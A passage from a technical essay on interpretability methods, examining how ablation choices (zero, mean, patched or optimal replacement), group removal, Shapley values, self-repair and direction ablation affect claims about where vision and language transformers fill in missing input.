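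The choice of probe could therefore completely change what an ablation appears to locate. A researcher who applies the encoder's probe to the encoder's features might find the parts that carry information from earlier frames to the closed box, but those parts may have no effect on whether the predictor puts a ball inside it. The experiments use only 60 simple rendered scenes at each point, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary video, but the mismatch between the probes is too large to be explained by a few unusual scenes.

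### A test for completion

A response is good evidence of completion if it concerns the absent region, changes with the context that determines the missing content, and disappears in matched controls where that context is gone. All three conditions are necessary. For example, Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on synthetic scenes with balls in boxes until it predicted the ball inside the box in every test scene. But in the moving-ball test, when they made the end of the strip visible and empty, the trained predictor still favoured "present" in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes until 1.6 seconds. It had learned to predict that hidden balls persist, but it didn't use the later evidence that this one had gone.

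Xie and Alanwar's tests of Cosmos, a model that predicts the next piece of a video, show why the choice of control matters. Cosmos gave 20.1 nats (a unit of log-probability) more support to finding a ball inside a moving box when a ball had entered it than when the box had never contained one. This advantage disappeared when the control was a scene in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed (−2.7 nats after about one second and −10.3 after two). Cosmos was predicting a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box.

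To see how the criterion would work for an MAE, imagine a thick black line that enters a hidden square from the left, halfway up. It leaves through either the top or the bottom, so the natural completion is a curve that turns up or down. The two pictures are mirror images with the same left-hand piece and the same amount of black. The hidden square is five patches wide, and the researcher scores only the inner nine patches, away from the visible line. If $E_{\text{up}}$ and $E_{\text{down}}$ are the squared errors against the two possible curves, the score is

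$$T = \frac{E_{\text{down}} - E_{\text{up}}}{E_{\text{down}} + E_{\text{up}}}$$

Completion should make $T$ positive when the line leaves through the top and negative when it leaves through the bottom. A blank square or a straight continuation from the left would give zero in both cases. The network might still get the right sign by extending the upper or lower piece a long way into the gap. The researcher can check for this by turning the left-hand piece upright, so that it no longer points into the square. $T$ should then move towards zero if the network was joining the two pieces, but hardly change if it was only extending the other piece.

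The same pictures would easily mislead the other measures. A classifier could tell "up" from "down" by looking at where the line leaves the square. The network's activity for the whole picture could resemble its activity for the correct complete curve for the same reason. A probe trained directly on the hidden positions might learn only that there is a line above or below. It would be better to train the probe on pictures where the curve is visible, then apply it to the decoder's activity at the inner hidden positions.

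If the MAE passed, the researcher could remove decoder heads and measure how much this shrinks the difference in $T$ between the two pictures and how much it damages ordinary drawing.

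## What replaces the removed part, and what the damage is compared with

An ablated component's output has to be replaced with some value, because the next layer still requires an input. The choice of that value and the choice of what to compare the damage with can both greatly change how important the component looks.

### Four replacements

Let $A(x)$ be a component's output on input $x$, and let $M(x,a)$ be the network's output on $x$ when the researcher sets that component's output to $a$. The intact network's output is $M(x, A(x))$.

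| Method | Output after the replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $M(x, 0)$ | What happens if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $M(x, \bar{A})$, where $\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}[A(X)]$ | What happens if it contributes the same average to every input? |
| Activation replacement | $M(x, A(x'))$ | How much of the difference between $x$ and $x'$ acts through this component? |
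| Optimal ablation | $M(x, a^*)$, where $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X,A(X))\big)$ | How well can the rest of the network do without information from this component? |

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered network's output is from the intact network's. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the removed part with the constant that does the least damage.

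Suppose a head outputs 5 when the segments of a contour line up and 3 when they don't, and the network's score equals the head's output. Half the pictures are of each kind, so the head's average output is 4. On an aligned picture, zeroing the head lowers the score by 5 points, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and activation replacement, which inserts the head's output from the disrupted picture, lowers it by 2. Disrupting the picture itself also lowers the score by 2, so only activation replacement gives the effect of alignment.

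Zero ablation gives too large an effect because it also removes the 3 points that the head contributes whether or not the segments line up. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, mean ablation gives too small an effect because half the pictures used to compute the average are aligned. If nine in ten were aligned, the average would be 4.8 and the measured effect would fall to 0.2, although the head would be doing the same thing.

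With squared error, the best constant in this example is also 4. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the error is squared and the network's output depends linearly on the component. They don't expect that to hold in most real cases, because deep networks are highly nonlinear.

### Missing information and wrong information

Replacing a component's value deletes the information it carried about the input and may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". They imagine a network that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best the network can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 1. Both interventions remove the same information, but the second produces a much larger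 error.

Li and Janson compared replacements for each of 156 parts (attention heads and the small networks that follow them) of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to name the person who receives something. Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median part, it did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation, and 17.7 per cent as much as inserting the part's output on a random other input. A constant carries no information about the current input, so any damage beyond the optimal constant's must come from the replacement. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical part's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement.

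The choice of replacement also changed which parts ranked highest. When they took the replacement from a closely matched sentence with different names, the ranking correlated at 0.590 with the zero-ablation ranking, 0.825 with the mean-ablation ranking and 0.907 with the optimal-ablation ranking. This matters for work on completion because Li and colleagues zeroed the MAE's heads, while the continuity-head study replaced them with averages.

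Zero would be a fairer replacement in a network trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes units during training so that the network learns to work without them. But such training also encourages the network to do the same work in several places, which makes that work harder to locate. Optimal ablation avoids retraining, but fitting the constant may activate a route that the intact network doesn't use, as Li and Janson acknowledge. The component would then look less important than it is.

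Sometimes the replacement makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The effect can also depend on the test. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a test that removed a selected set of components scored 81 per cent with zeros, 74 with averages and 75 with values from other inputs. When the researchers instead kept only the selected set and replaced everything else, the model kept its original prediction in 33, 5 and 3 per cent of cases. Zeros did best partly because they also removed components that had made the answer less likely.

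The same could happen in a test that keeps the MAE's top eight decoder heads and zeroes others. Such a test would be worth repeating with average activity, and with activity from other pictures, in place of the zeros.

### Breaking a completion and restoring one

Activation replacement can run in either direction, and Li and colleagues used both to rank the MAE's heads. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that breaking a completion with activity from a disrupted picture tests whether the original activity was necessary, while restoring one with activity from an aligned picture tests whether that activity is sufficient; neither result implies the other.

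Suppose one head carries the position of a line's left end into the gap, another carries the position of the right end, and a later component draws the line only if it receives both. Disrupting either head breaks the line. If both are disrupted, restoring just one doesn't bring the line back, because the other end is still wrong. Suppose instead that the later component needs only one end. Disrupting one head then has no effect, since the other still works, but if both are disrupted, restoring either one brings the line back. A researcher who only disrupted heads, or only restored them, would miss both heads in one of these networks.

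Restoration also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an early head to combine the two words and a later neuron to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover the answer, because its activity already reflects what the early head did. Similarly, restoring a head in the MAE's last layer might be enough to bring back a contour that earlier layers had inferred.

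Either way, the method finds only components whose activity differs between the two pictures. If the disrupted picture contains the same segments at different angles, a head that puts dark pixels in any gap near other dark pixels will behave much the same in both, so the test will not detect it. The same head will look important if the disrupted picture is blank. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend closely matched pairs when searching for components and a wider range of inputs when testing a proposed explanation.

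They also warn that a score based on the difference between two answers can improve when a replacement merely damages the network. The up-or-down curve test has this problem. Suppose the intact network gives $T = 0.6$ for the upward curve and $-0.6$ for the downward one. If inserting activity from the upward run into the downward run makes the network leave the gap blank, $T$ rises to 0, which looks like half of a successful restoration. Reporting the error against each curve separately would reveal the failure.

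### A transformer that fills in missing numbers

The clearest example of these methods applied to missing input is in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer with four layers of eight heads on 7 by 7 matrices, with about 30 per cent of the entries hidden. Every matrix had a rank of at most 2, which means that each row is a weighted mixture of the same two rows, so a hidden entry depends on the visible ones. The network outputs the whole matrix, so researchers can measure how well it fills in the hidden entries and copies the visible ones in the same run.

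For roughly the first 15,000 training steps, the network copied the visible entries and predicted values close to 0 for the hidden ones. Then its error on the hidden entries fell sharply. Always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of about 0.22, because each entry is the sum of two products of random numbers between −1 and 1, and each product has a variance of 1/9.

After training, Gopalani and colleagues made every head attend equally to all 49 positions. The error on hidden entries rose from 0.0128 to 0.2183, about what the network would get by answering 0. The error on visible entries rose from 0.00009 to 0.0037, a larger relative increase (40 times, compared with 17), but still small beside 0.2183. The network could no longer complete the matrix, but it could still copy most of what it was given.

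Equal attention might have produced activity that the rest of the network couldn't handle, so they also tried activation replacement. They ran the network on a matrix $X$ and saved the output of every attention head. Then they ran it on $-X$, which has the same rank but every sign reversed, and replaced each head's output with the saved one. Although the input was now $-X$, the predictions for the hidden entries were close to those of $X$, with an error of about 0.014 against $X$ and 0.807 against $-X$.

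Gopalani and colleagues correctly conclude that the attention heads are causally relevant to the missing entries, but the architecture guarantees this result if the same entries are hidden in both runs. A hidden position starts with the same mask marker and position code whether the input is $X$ or $-X$, and only attention can then bring in information from other positions. If the researcher replaces the attention outputs in every layer with those from the run on $X$, all later activity at the hidden position must match that run, so the error of 0.014 is the network's usual error.

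The same would happen in a masked autoencoder, because its decoder starts every hidden patch from the same placeholder. Inserting all the attention outputs from another picture with the same mask would therefore reproduce that picture's completion exactly. To learn where completion happens, the researcher has to replace the outputs of some heads and leave the others unchanged.

Gopalani and colleagues came closer to this when they ablated groups of heads, most of them grouped by what the heads attended to, by making their attention uniform. The rise per head below is the total rise divided by the number of heads.

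| What the heads attend to | Heads | Hidden-entry error, intact | Hidden-entry error, ablated | Rise per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible entries only | 9 in layers 2–3 | 0.0142 | 0.1885 | 0.019 |
| Mostly the middle row, whatever the input | 6 in layer 1 | 0.0157 | 0.1038 | 0.015 |
| The longest unbroken visible column | 3 in layer 2 | 0.0160 | 0.0370 | 0.007 |
| The only visible entry in a row | 3 in layers 2–4 | 0.0117 | 0.0245 | 0.004 |
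| The position itself | 2 in layer 4 | 0.0150 | 0.0260 | 0.006 |
| No clear pattern | 5 in layers 3–4 | 0.0143 | 0.0158 | 0.0003 |

(The intact errors differ because each test used new matrices. One head in layer 3 appears in both the first and last groups.)

None of these ablations raised the error on visible entries above 0.0003, so the damage was almost entirely to completion. But it is hard to say which kind of head matters most. The first group contains nine of the 16 heads in layers 2 and 3. Removing any nine of those 16 might do similar damage, and Gopalani and colleagues don't report a random group for comparison. The five heads with no clear pattern are a poor substitute because four of them are in the last layer, where an ablation has no later layers to affect.

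Another intervention shows how wrong information differs from missing information. Shuffling the network's position codes raised the error on hidden entries to 0.569, far above the 0.22 for always answering 0. The network was still filling the gaps, but it was probably combining numbers from the wrong rows and columns. A researcher who measured importance by the size of the damage would conclude that the position codes matter more than twice as much as attention, because the error was only 0.218 when attention was damaged.

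This is an early result from a small model, and the largest matrices in the study were 15 by 15. A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), examines why training stalls before the sudden improvement, but not where completion happens.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, went further with a simpler network that had attention but no other processing between layers. They hid a corner block $D$ of a low-rank matrix and left the other three blocks, $A$, $B$ and $C$, visible. By simplifying the trained weights, they found that each layer adds a multiple of $BA^\top C$ to its estimate of $D$ and then adjusts the visible blocks for the next layer. This rule reproduced the network's activity at each layer with an error below 0.0006. Cutting from eight heads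 per layer to one had little effect.

In Lutz and colleagues' network, each layer repeats the same calculation to complete the input, so it makes little sense to ask which head performs the completion. The matrices in Gopalani and colleagues' study may allow a similar solution, since a version of their model with 12 layers and one head per layer did about as well as the original. But Lutz and colleagues' network is much simpler than an image transformer, and a hidden block in a low-rank matrix follows an exact rule that the hidden part of a photograph doesn't.

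### Information that a network contains but may not use

The newest matrix-completion network, a transformer described in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with about 78 million parameters. The researchers tested whether a linear readout of its activity could recover the weights that define each row as a mixture of a few patterns. On held-out rows, the readout explained 99 per cent of the variation in these weights for matrices of the lowest relative rank, and 86 per cent for the highest they tried.

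Saha and colleagues only read the network's activity and didn't change it, so they haven't shown that the network uses the weights to fill in the missing entries. The weights are exactly what a network would need for this, but this one could carry them and compute the missing entries in another way.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case where reading activity with probes and replacing it give different answers. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. Like many vision transformers, it has an extra position, the CLS token, that gathers information about the whole image for the classifier. They used probes to read the count from different positions, then replaced the activity at those positions with activity from a paired image.

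In one pair, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. In the early layers, inserting the activity for B into the second run changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, inserting the activity for A also changed the answer to 2, although A was present in both images. The patch showing A must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, yet probes could recover the count only weakly from such patches in those layers.

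In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those patches no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

This follows partly from the design, because if the classifier reads only the CLS token, as is usual, object patches can't affect the answer after the last attention step. But in a test with four objects, replacing an object patch had already stopped affecting the answer by the tenth layer, even though later attention layers could still have read it. The middle-layer CLS token may have little effect because later layers keep adding information from the patches to it.

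The weak probe results are less certain. The full image set had only 1,000 examples, 750 of them for training, and each position's activity consists of 768 numbers. If the probes used the same split, they may have had too few examples to find information that was there. The replacement results come from 20 pairs of simple images and one trained network. Still, the final-layer result shows that being able to read information accurately from a network's activity doesn't establish that the network uses it.

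Probes give limited evidence about completion. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 networks, including an MAE and BeiT. The researchers trained probes on photographs to tell patches of the foreground object from background patches, then applied them to images with random textures. Many probes still worked well, and most also favoured convex regions in artificial images. Probes for untrained networks did much worse, as did simple rules based on a region's size or location.

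These are good controls for what the activity contains. The probes clearly read more than texture or photographers' tendency to put objects in the middle. But the paper also says that the networks rely on shape cues, and its experiments, which all use probes, don't test whether BEiT uses this information when it fills the notch in a dart. A researcher could test that by moving the activity along the direction the probe reads, from "background" towards "foreground", and checking whether BEiT then fills in more of the notch.

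### Controls for a claim about location

The most useful control is the same ablation on a disrupted picture. If $E$ is the error in the hidden region and $c$ is the component, the damage specific to alignment is

$$S(c) = \big[E_{\text{without } c} - E_{\text{intact}}\big]_{\text{aligned}} - \big[E_{\text{without } c} - E_{\text{intact}}\big]_{\text{disrupted}}$$

This comparison can also correct for a poor choice of replacement. In the earlier example, the head outputs 5 on aligned pictures and 3 on disrupted ones. Zeroing it lowers these outputs by 5 and 3, a difference of 2. Mean ablation lowers the aligned output by 1 and raises the disrupted one by 1, again a difference of 2. Any constant replacement $a$ gives the same result, since $(5-a)-(3-a)=2$. In a real network, the replacement doesn't cancel exactly, and the error on disrupted pictures may already be so high that it can't rise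 much further. Reporting the two changes as well as their difference is therefore useful.

Researchers can check for more general damage by testing the ablated network on intact input. The matrix network outputs the visible entries as well as the missing ones, so every run includes this control. A masked autoencoder doesn't provide it, because it isn't trained to redraw visible patches. A reasonable substitute is to hide a patch of even texture, which the network can fill in from the immediate surroundings. If removing a head spoils this patch too, the head probably contributes to drawing in general. For a Kanizsa network, real squares can serve as the intact input.

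Removing random components shows how much damage to expect from removing that many parts. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads from Llama lowered its maths score by about 6 points, compared with about 40 for the selected maths heads. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, as they did in the continuity-head study, because an early head can affect everything after it. A single random set isn't enough to judge whether the difference is due to chance. If the selected heads mattered no more than random ones, the probability that they would do more damage than all of 20 matched random sets would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

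Activation replacement also needs a control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends inserting unrelated activity for comparison. For contours, a researcher could take a head's activity from a different picture whose segments also line up. If that does as much harm as activity from a disrupted picture, the harm may come from using another picture's activity rather than from losing information about alignment.

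Researchers need to rank the heads on one set of pictures and test them on another, as in Li and colleagues' contour experiment. Even if none of the MAE's 128 decoder heads had any effect, the top-ranked head would appear to have an effect of about 2.6 standard errors by chance. Separate data are even more important with optimal ablation because the researcher fits the replacement as well as choosing the head. In a test of how a language model recalls facts, Li and Janson fitted their constants on 60 per cent of the examples and measured the results on the rest.

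## What removing parts one at a time misses

Even with a sensible replacement and good controls, ablating one head shows only what it contributes while all the others are working. Researchers often treat the result as the head's own importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that this assumes removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. That is often false in transformers, because heads read each other's output from the residual stream and later components can make up for a missing one.

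### Spare heads and heads that need each other

In the earlier example, two heads, A and B, carry the positions of a line's two ends into a gap. The network scores 1 if it fills the gap correctly and 0 if it doesn't. One version of the network can fill the gap correctly with either head alone, and another needs both.

| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of single losses | Loss without both |
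|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either of two heads is enough on its own, removing one at a time has no effect, so single ablation misses both. If the network needs both heads, single ablation finds them, but removing either one drops performance from 1 to 0, so the measured losses add up to 2 when the most the network can lose is 1.

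Larger networks can combine the two patterns. Suppose heads A and B can together fill the gap, and so can heads C and D. The network still fills the gap after losing any one head, or both A and B, but not after losing A and C, because neither pair is then complete. *Lost in translation*, a paper that discusses causation in the brain, calls a part like A an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is unnecessary but sufficient.

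The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide the credit. A researcher removes all the components, restores them one at a time in some order, and records how much the score rises as each one returns. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $P_i$ is the set of components restored before component $i$, and $v(P)$ is the score when only the components in $P$ are working.

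Two heads can return in two orders. If either suffices, the one that returns first adds 1 and the other adds 0. If the network needs both, the one that returns first adds 0 and the other adds 1. Each head averages 0.5 in both networks. The values now add up to the correct total, but they don't distinguish a spare head from one that is useless without its partner. The interaction between the heads does:

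$$I(A,B) = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

This is $+1$ when either head suffices and $-1$ when the network needs both.

The 128 heads in the MAE decoder that Li and colleagues studied form 8,128 pairs. Testing every pair on their 40 contour pictures would take about 325,000 reconstructions, which is manageable, but a 5 per cent significance threshold would produce about 400 false positives if no heads interacted. The same heads form $2^{128}$ subsets, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and testing them all at a million subsets per second would take about $10^{25}$ years. The cumulative curve that Li and colleagues published follows only one order of removal.

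Squared error can also make independent heads appear to interact. Suppose a pixel should have a value of 1 and each of two heads adds 0.5 to it. The error is 0 with both heads, 0.25 with one and 1 with neither. Removing both heads raises the error by twice the sum of the increases from removing each alone, so the heads look partly redundant even though each adds 0.5 regardless of the other. Measuring the change in the pixel's value would avoid this.

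### Removing groups from vision networks

Two studies from 2026 show how badly single removals can predict the effect of removing a group. Neither measured completion.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied an image classifier that contains both attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which process image patches as a sequence. The smallest version has six of each. Replacing one block's output with its average lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.18 percentage points for a typical Mamba block and 0.49 for a typical attention block. Replacing the outputs of all six Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the individual losses. For all six attention blocks, the loss was 20.6 points, 7 times the sum.

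A classifier can often tolerate a small disturbance without changing its answer, but not a large one, so the blocks may not have been compensating for one another. Kousar and Zia therefore added disturbances of the same size at the same places, but shuffled the numbers in each so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. They used the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks so that the disturbances would still add up in the same way. The shuffled disturbances caused a drop of 1.8 points for the Mamba group and 7.8 for the attention group, so more than half the damage in each group came from losing what the blocks had computed.

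With single blocks, the shuffled disturbance did nearly as much damage as the real ablation. Removing blocks one at a time had therefore mostly measured how sensitive the network was to a disturbance at that point. Testing pairs didn't fully solve the problem. Nine of the 66 pairs did significantly more damage when removed together than when removed separately, but when Kousar and Zia ran the shuffled control on the four with the strongest effects, only one did significantly more damage than its control.

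Yang, Liu and Nie (*Beyond Head Importance*, 2026) ablated heads in groups from the start, using four video networks of 384 heads each. One was V-JEPA, the predecessor of the model in the hidden-ball tests. In each of 3,000 trials, they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with their average outputs, trained a new linear classifier on the network's output, and measured how well it recognised actions. They defined a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy over the trials in which it was replaced.

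This method is more likely to detect spare heads, because it sometimes removes their substitutes too. But it didn't find the group whose removal did the most damage. In V-JEPA, removing the 96 heads it ranked most important lowered the score by 34.3 points, while removing the 96 heads that attended to the nearest patches lowered it by 43.6.

Short-range heads can carry information a long way in small steps. Yang and colleagues kept either the shortest-range half of the heads or the longest-range half, slightly changed the input at the centre, and measured the response near the edge of the frame. The long-range heads produced the stronger response in early layers, but the short-range heads did in later layers.

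The same could happen in a network that fills in a contour. A head that links neighbouring patches can't carry information across a wide gap by itself, but several such heads in successive layers might. Removing one of them could do little harm if others provided another route. An MAE's decoder has placeholders in the gap that could relay information across it, although CrossMAE shows that a decoder can also learn to work without passing information between placeholders.

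Yang and colleagues also tried giving each short-range head a fixed attention pattern that didn't depend on the video, instead of removing the head. This recovered 56 per cent of the lost accuracy, compared with 27 per cent for the most important heads. If a fixed pattern restored a missing contour in an MAE, it would suggest that the heads were routinely moving information between nearby patches, not selecting patches because they lay on the same curve.

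### Self-repair

In self-repair, the remaining components offset the loss of an ablated one without retraining. Most of the direct evidence comes from language models and dates from 2022 to 2024. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 Small on the naming task that Li and Janson later used. They found "name mover" heads that copy the right name, and "backup" heads that took over when they removed the name movers. They suspected that dropout during training caused this backup behavior.

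In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the logit, or raw score, of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with activity from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

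Removing a layer should have lowered the score of the model's preferred answer by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers had lost an input too. For most layers, the drop was smaller. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLP layers had been lowering the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, these two kinds of change together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

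McGrath and colleagues use a small equation to show why an ablation can have no effect. Let $u$ be the input, $x$ a component that normally equals $u$, and $y$ the output:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Suppose a component outputs $x$ and a later part adds $f$ to it. If $f = -x$, the later part always cancels the component, so removing the component doesn't change the result. If $f$ is 0 when the component is intact and outputs $x = u$, but becomes $u$ when the component is removed, the later part replaces the missing output, so the result is also unchanged. The component contributes to the intact network's output only in the second case, but ablation gives the same result in both.

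Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost head.

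Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron to respond. Before producing its answer, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything left counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

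Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most. They treat this as a rough guide, and it may be too high because they counted negative values as zero before averaging. Vision transformers usually have the same kind of normalisation, so ablating them could produce the same effect.

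Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancelled a head's output and did so less after the head was removed. If a head adds 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes that response, so it lowers the total by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair generally works this way, with ablation reducing opposition that was already present in the intact model. On that account, no other component takes over the lost component's work. The paper also argues that the usual measurements become less reliable further from the output, which would explain why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

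A related pattern occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reversed each other's contributions in five of seven families of language models. When the researchers cancelled one layer's contribution before it reached the next, the next layer sometimes added part of it back. But GPT-2 has backup heads without showing this general pattern of reversal, so the pattern can't explain all self-repair. They also cite a study of vision transformers in which layers tended to reinforce each other, so image networks may not behave like language models.

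Self-repair appears to be untested in networks that fill in missing parts of an image. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies the related question of how language models recover from corrupted text. It disables 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time by making their attention uniform, using three random subsets of each size. There are 70 ways to choose 4 heads from 8, so three samples can't show which heads matter. Heads in other layers can also compensate for the disabled ones.

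A researcher could test whether later components in an MAE compensate for a missing decoder head by ablating the head twice, once normally and once with all later components fixed at their activity in the intact network. If the error rises more when they are fixed, they normally offset some of the damage. The test would work best for late heads. An early head acts mostly through later components, so fixing them would also block the damage that removing the head normally causes.

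Rushing and Nanda informally observe that heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired after ablation. The continuity heads in vision transformers have a somewhat similar role, linking neighbouring patches, so ablating them one at a time may be more informative than doing the same to later heads.

### A 19-neuron network that plays a game

Ablating even a tiny network with fixed weights can give misleading results. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a 19-neuron network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and connection individually, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

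Removing neuron 0 did almost no harm, so the neuron seemed unimportant. But in tests that removed one connection at a time, the most important connection was the one from neuron 0 to itself. Removing the whole neuron had taken away that connection and ten others.

When active, neuron 0 made the player do nothing. An input called −4 excited the neuron, and the neuron's connection to itself inhibited it. When the researchers cut the self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the player stopped acting. When they also cut the connection from −4, the neuron's activity stayed low and the network played normally again. Removing neuron 0 altogether also restored normal play.

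A simplified version shows how the Shapley value detects the harmful input connection. Let the score be 1 if the network plays normally and 0 if it freezes. It freezes only when the input connection is present and the self-connection is missing. The two connections can be added in either order. Depending on the order, the self-connection adds 0 or 1, averaging 0.5, and the input connection adds −1 or 0, averaging −0.5. Removing only the input connection from the full network doesn't change the score, so single ablation would miss it.

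Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals gave a biased picture. That is fair for the connections, but less clear for neuron 0, which had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. They explain why removing the whole neuron was harmless, but not why it should rank first overall. Single ablation correctly showed that the otherwise intact network could play without it, whereas the Shapley value averages the neuron's contribution over networks with many other parts missing.

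They also compared how much each removal changed the correlations between neurons' activity. This measure agreed with the single-removal results but not with the Shapley values. This agreement could easily give a researcher false confidence, because both measures came from removing one part at a time.

Sampling is feasible for an MAE's decoder. With 1,000 orders, 128 heads and 40 pictures, it would take about 5.1 million reconstructions. Kousar and Zia report that the smallest MambaVision processes 50,000 images in about two minutes. At that speed, sampling would take around three and a half hours, though an MAE might be slower.

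A bigger problem is that Shapley values measure each head's effect with half the other heads missing on average, because the heads are taken in random order. The MAE would probably complete very little in that state, so its Shapley values would mostly describe a network that no longer works. Removing at most a random quarter of the heads, the share Yang and colleagues removed, would keep the network closer to intact. The result would no longer be a true Shapley value, but it might be more useful for finding where completion happens.

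### When functions share neurons

A single ablation can also remove too much, because one neuron may contribute to several functions. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors seemed essential to only one game. But a transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game, so Jonas and Kording considered the result misleading.

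In a network, suppose two neurons together carry a contour signal $c$ and a texture signal $t$:

$$n_1 = c + t, \qquad n_2 = c - t$$

A later layer can recover the contour signal $c$ as $(n_1+n_2)/2$ and the texture signal $t$ as $(n_1-n_2)/2$. Setting $n_1$ to zero changes the recovered contour signal to $(c-t)/2$ and the recovered texture signal to $(t-c)/2$. Removing either neuron therefore halves each signal and mixes it with the other. A researcher would correctly conclude that neither neuron is specialised for contours, but might wrongly infer that the network doesn't handle contours separately.

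The alternative is to remove a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron. If $h$ is the list of activations and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the altered activations are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

With $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two neurons become $(t, -t)$. The contour signal is gone and the texture signal is intact.

Finding the right direction is difficult. A probe can suggest one, but the network may not use it. Kousar and Zia cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing activity along a chosen direction affected behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Removing a direction can do this too. Suppose one neuron carries a signal $x$ that later layers ignore, while another is always 0 but would affect the output if it became active. Removing the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(x, 0)$ into $(x/2, -x/2)$. This puts the signal into the second neuron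 and changes the output, although the intact network never used the signal.

Networks may also carry more signals than they have neurons, in which case the directions representing those signals must overlap. If two neurons carry three signals in directions 120 degrees apart, removing one direction also removes a quarter of the squared strength of each of the other two signals. It might therefore be hard to remove a completion direction without affecting some ordinary drawing.

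The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that where one layer reversed part of the previous layer's output, it cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. Removing a direction just before a layer that cancels it should do little, even if the same direction matters elsewhere.

### Cutting connections

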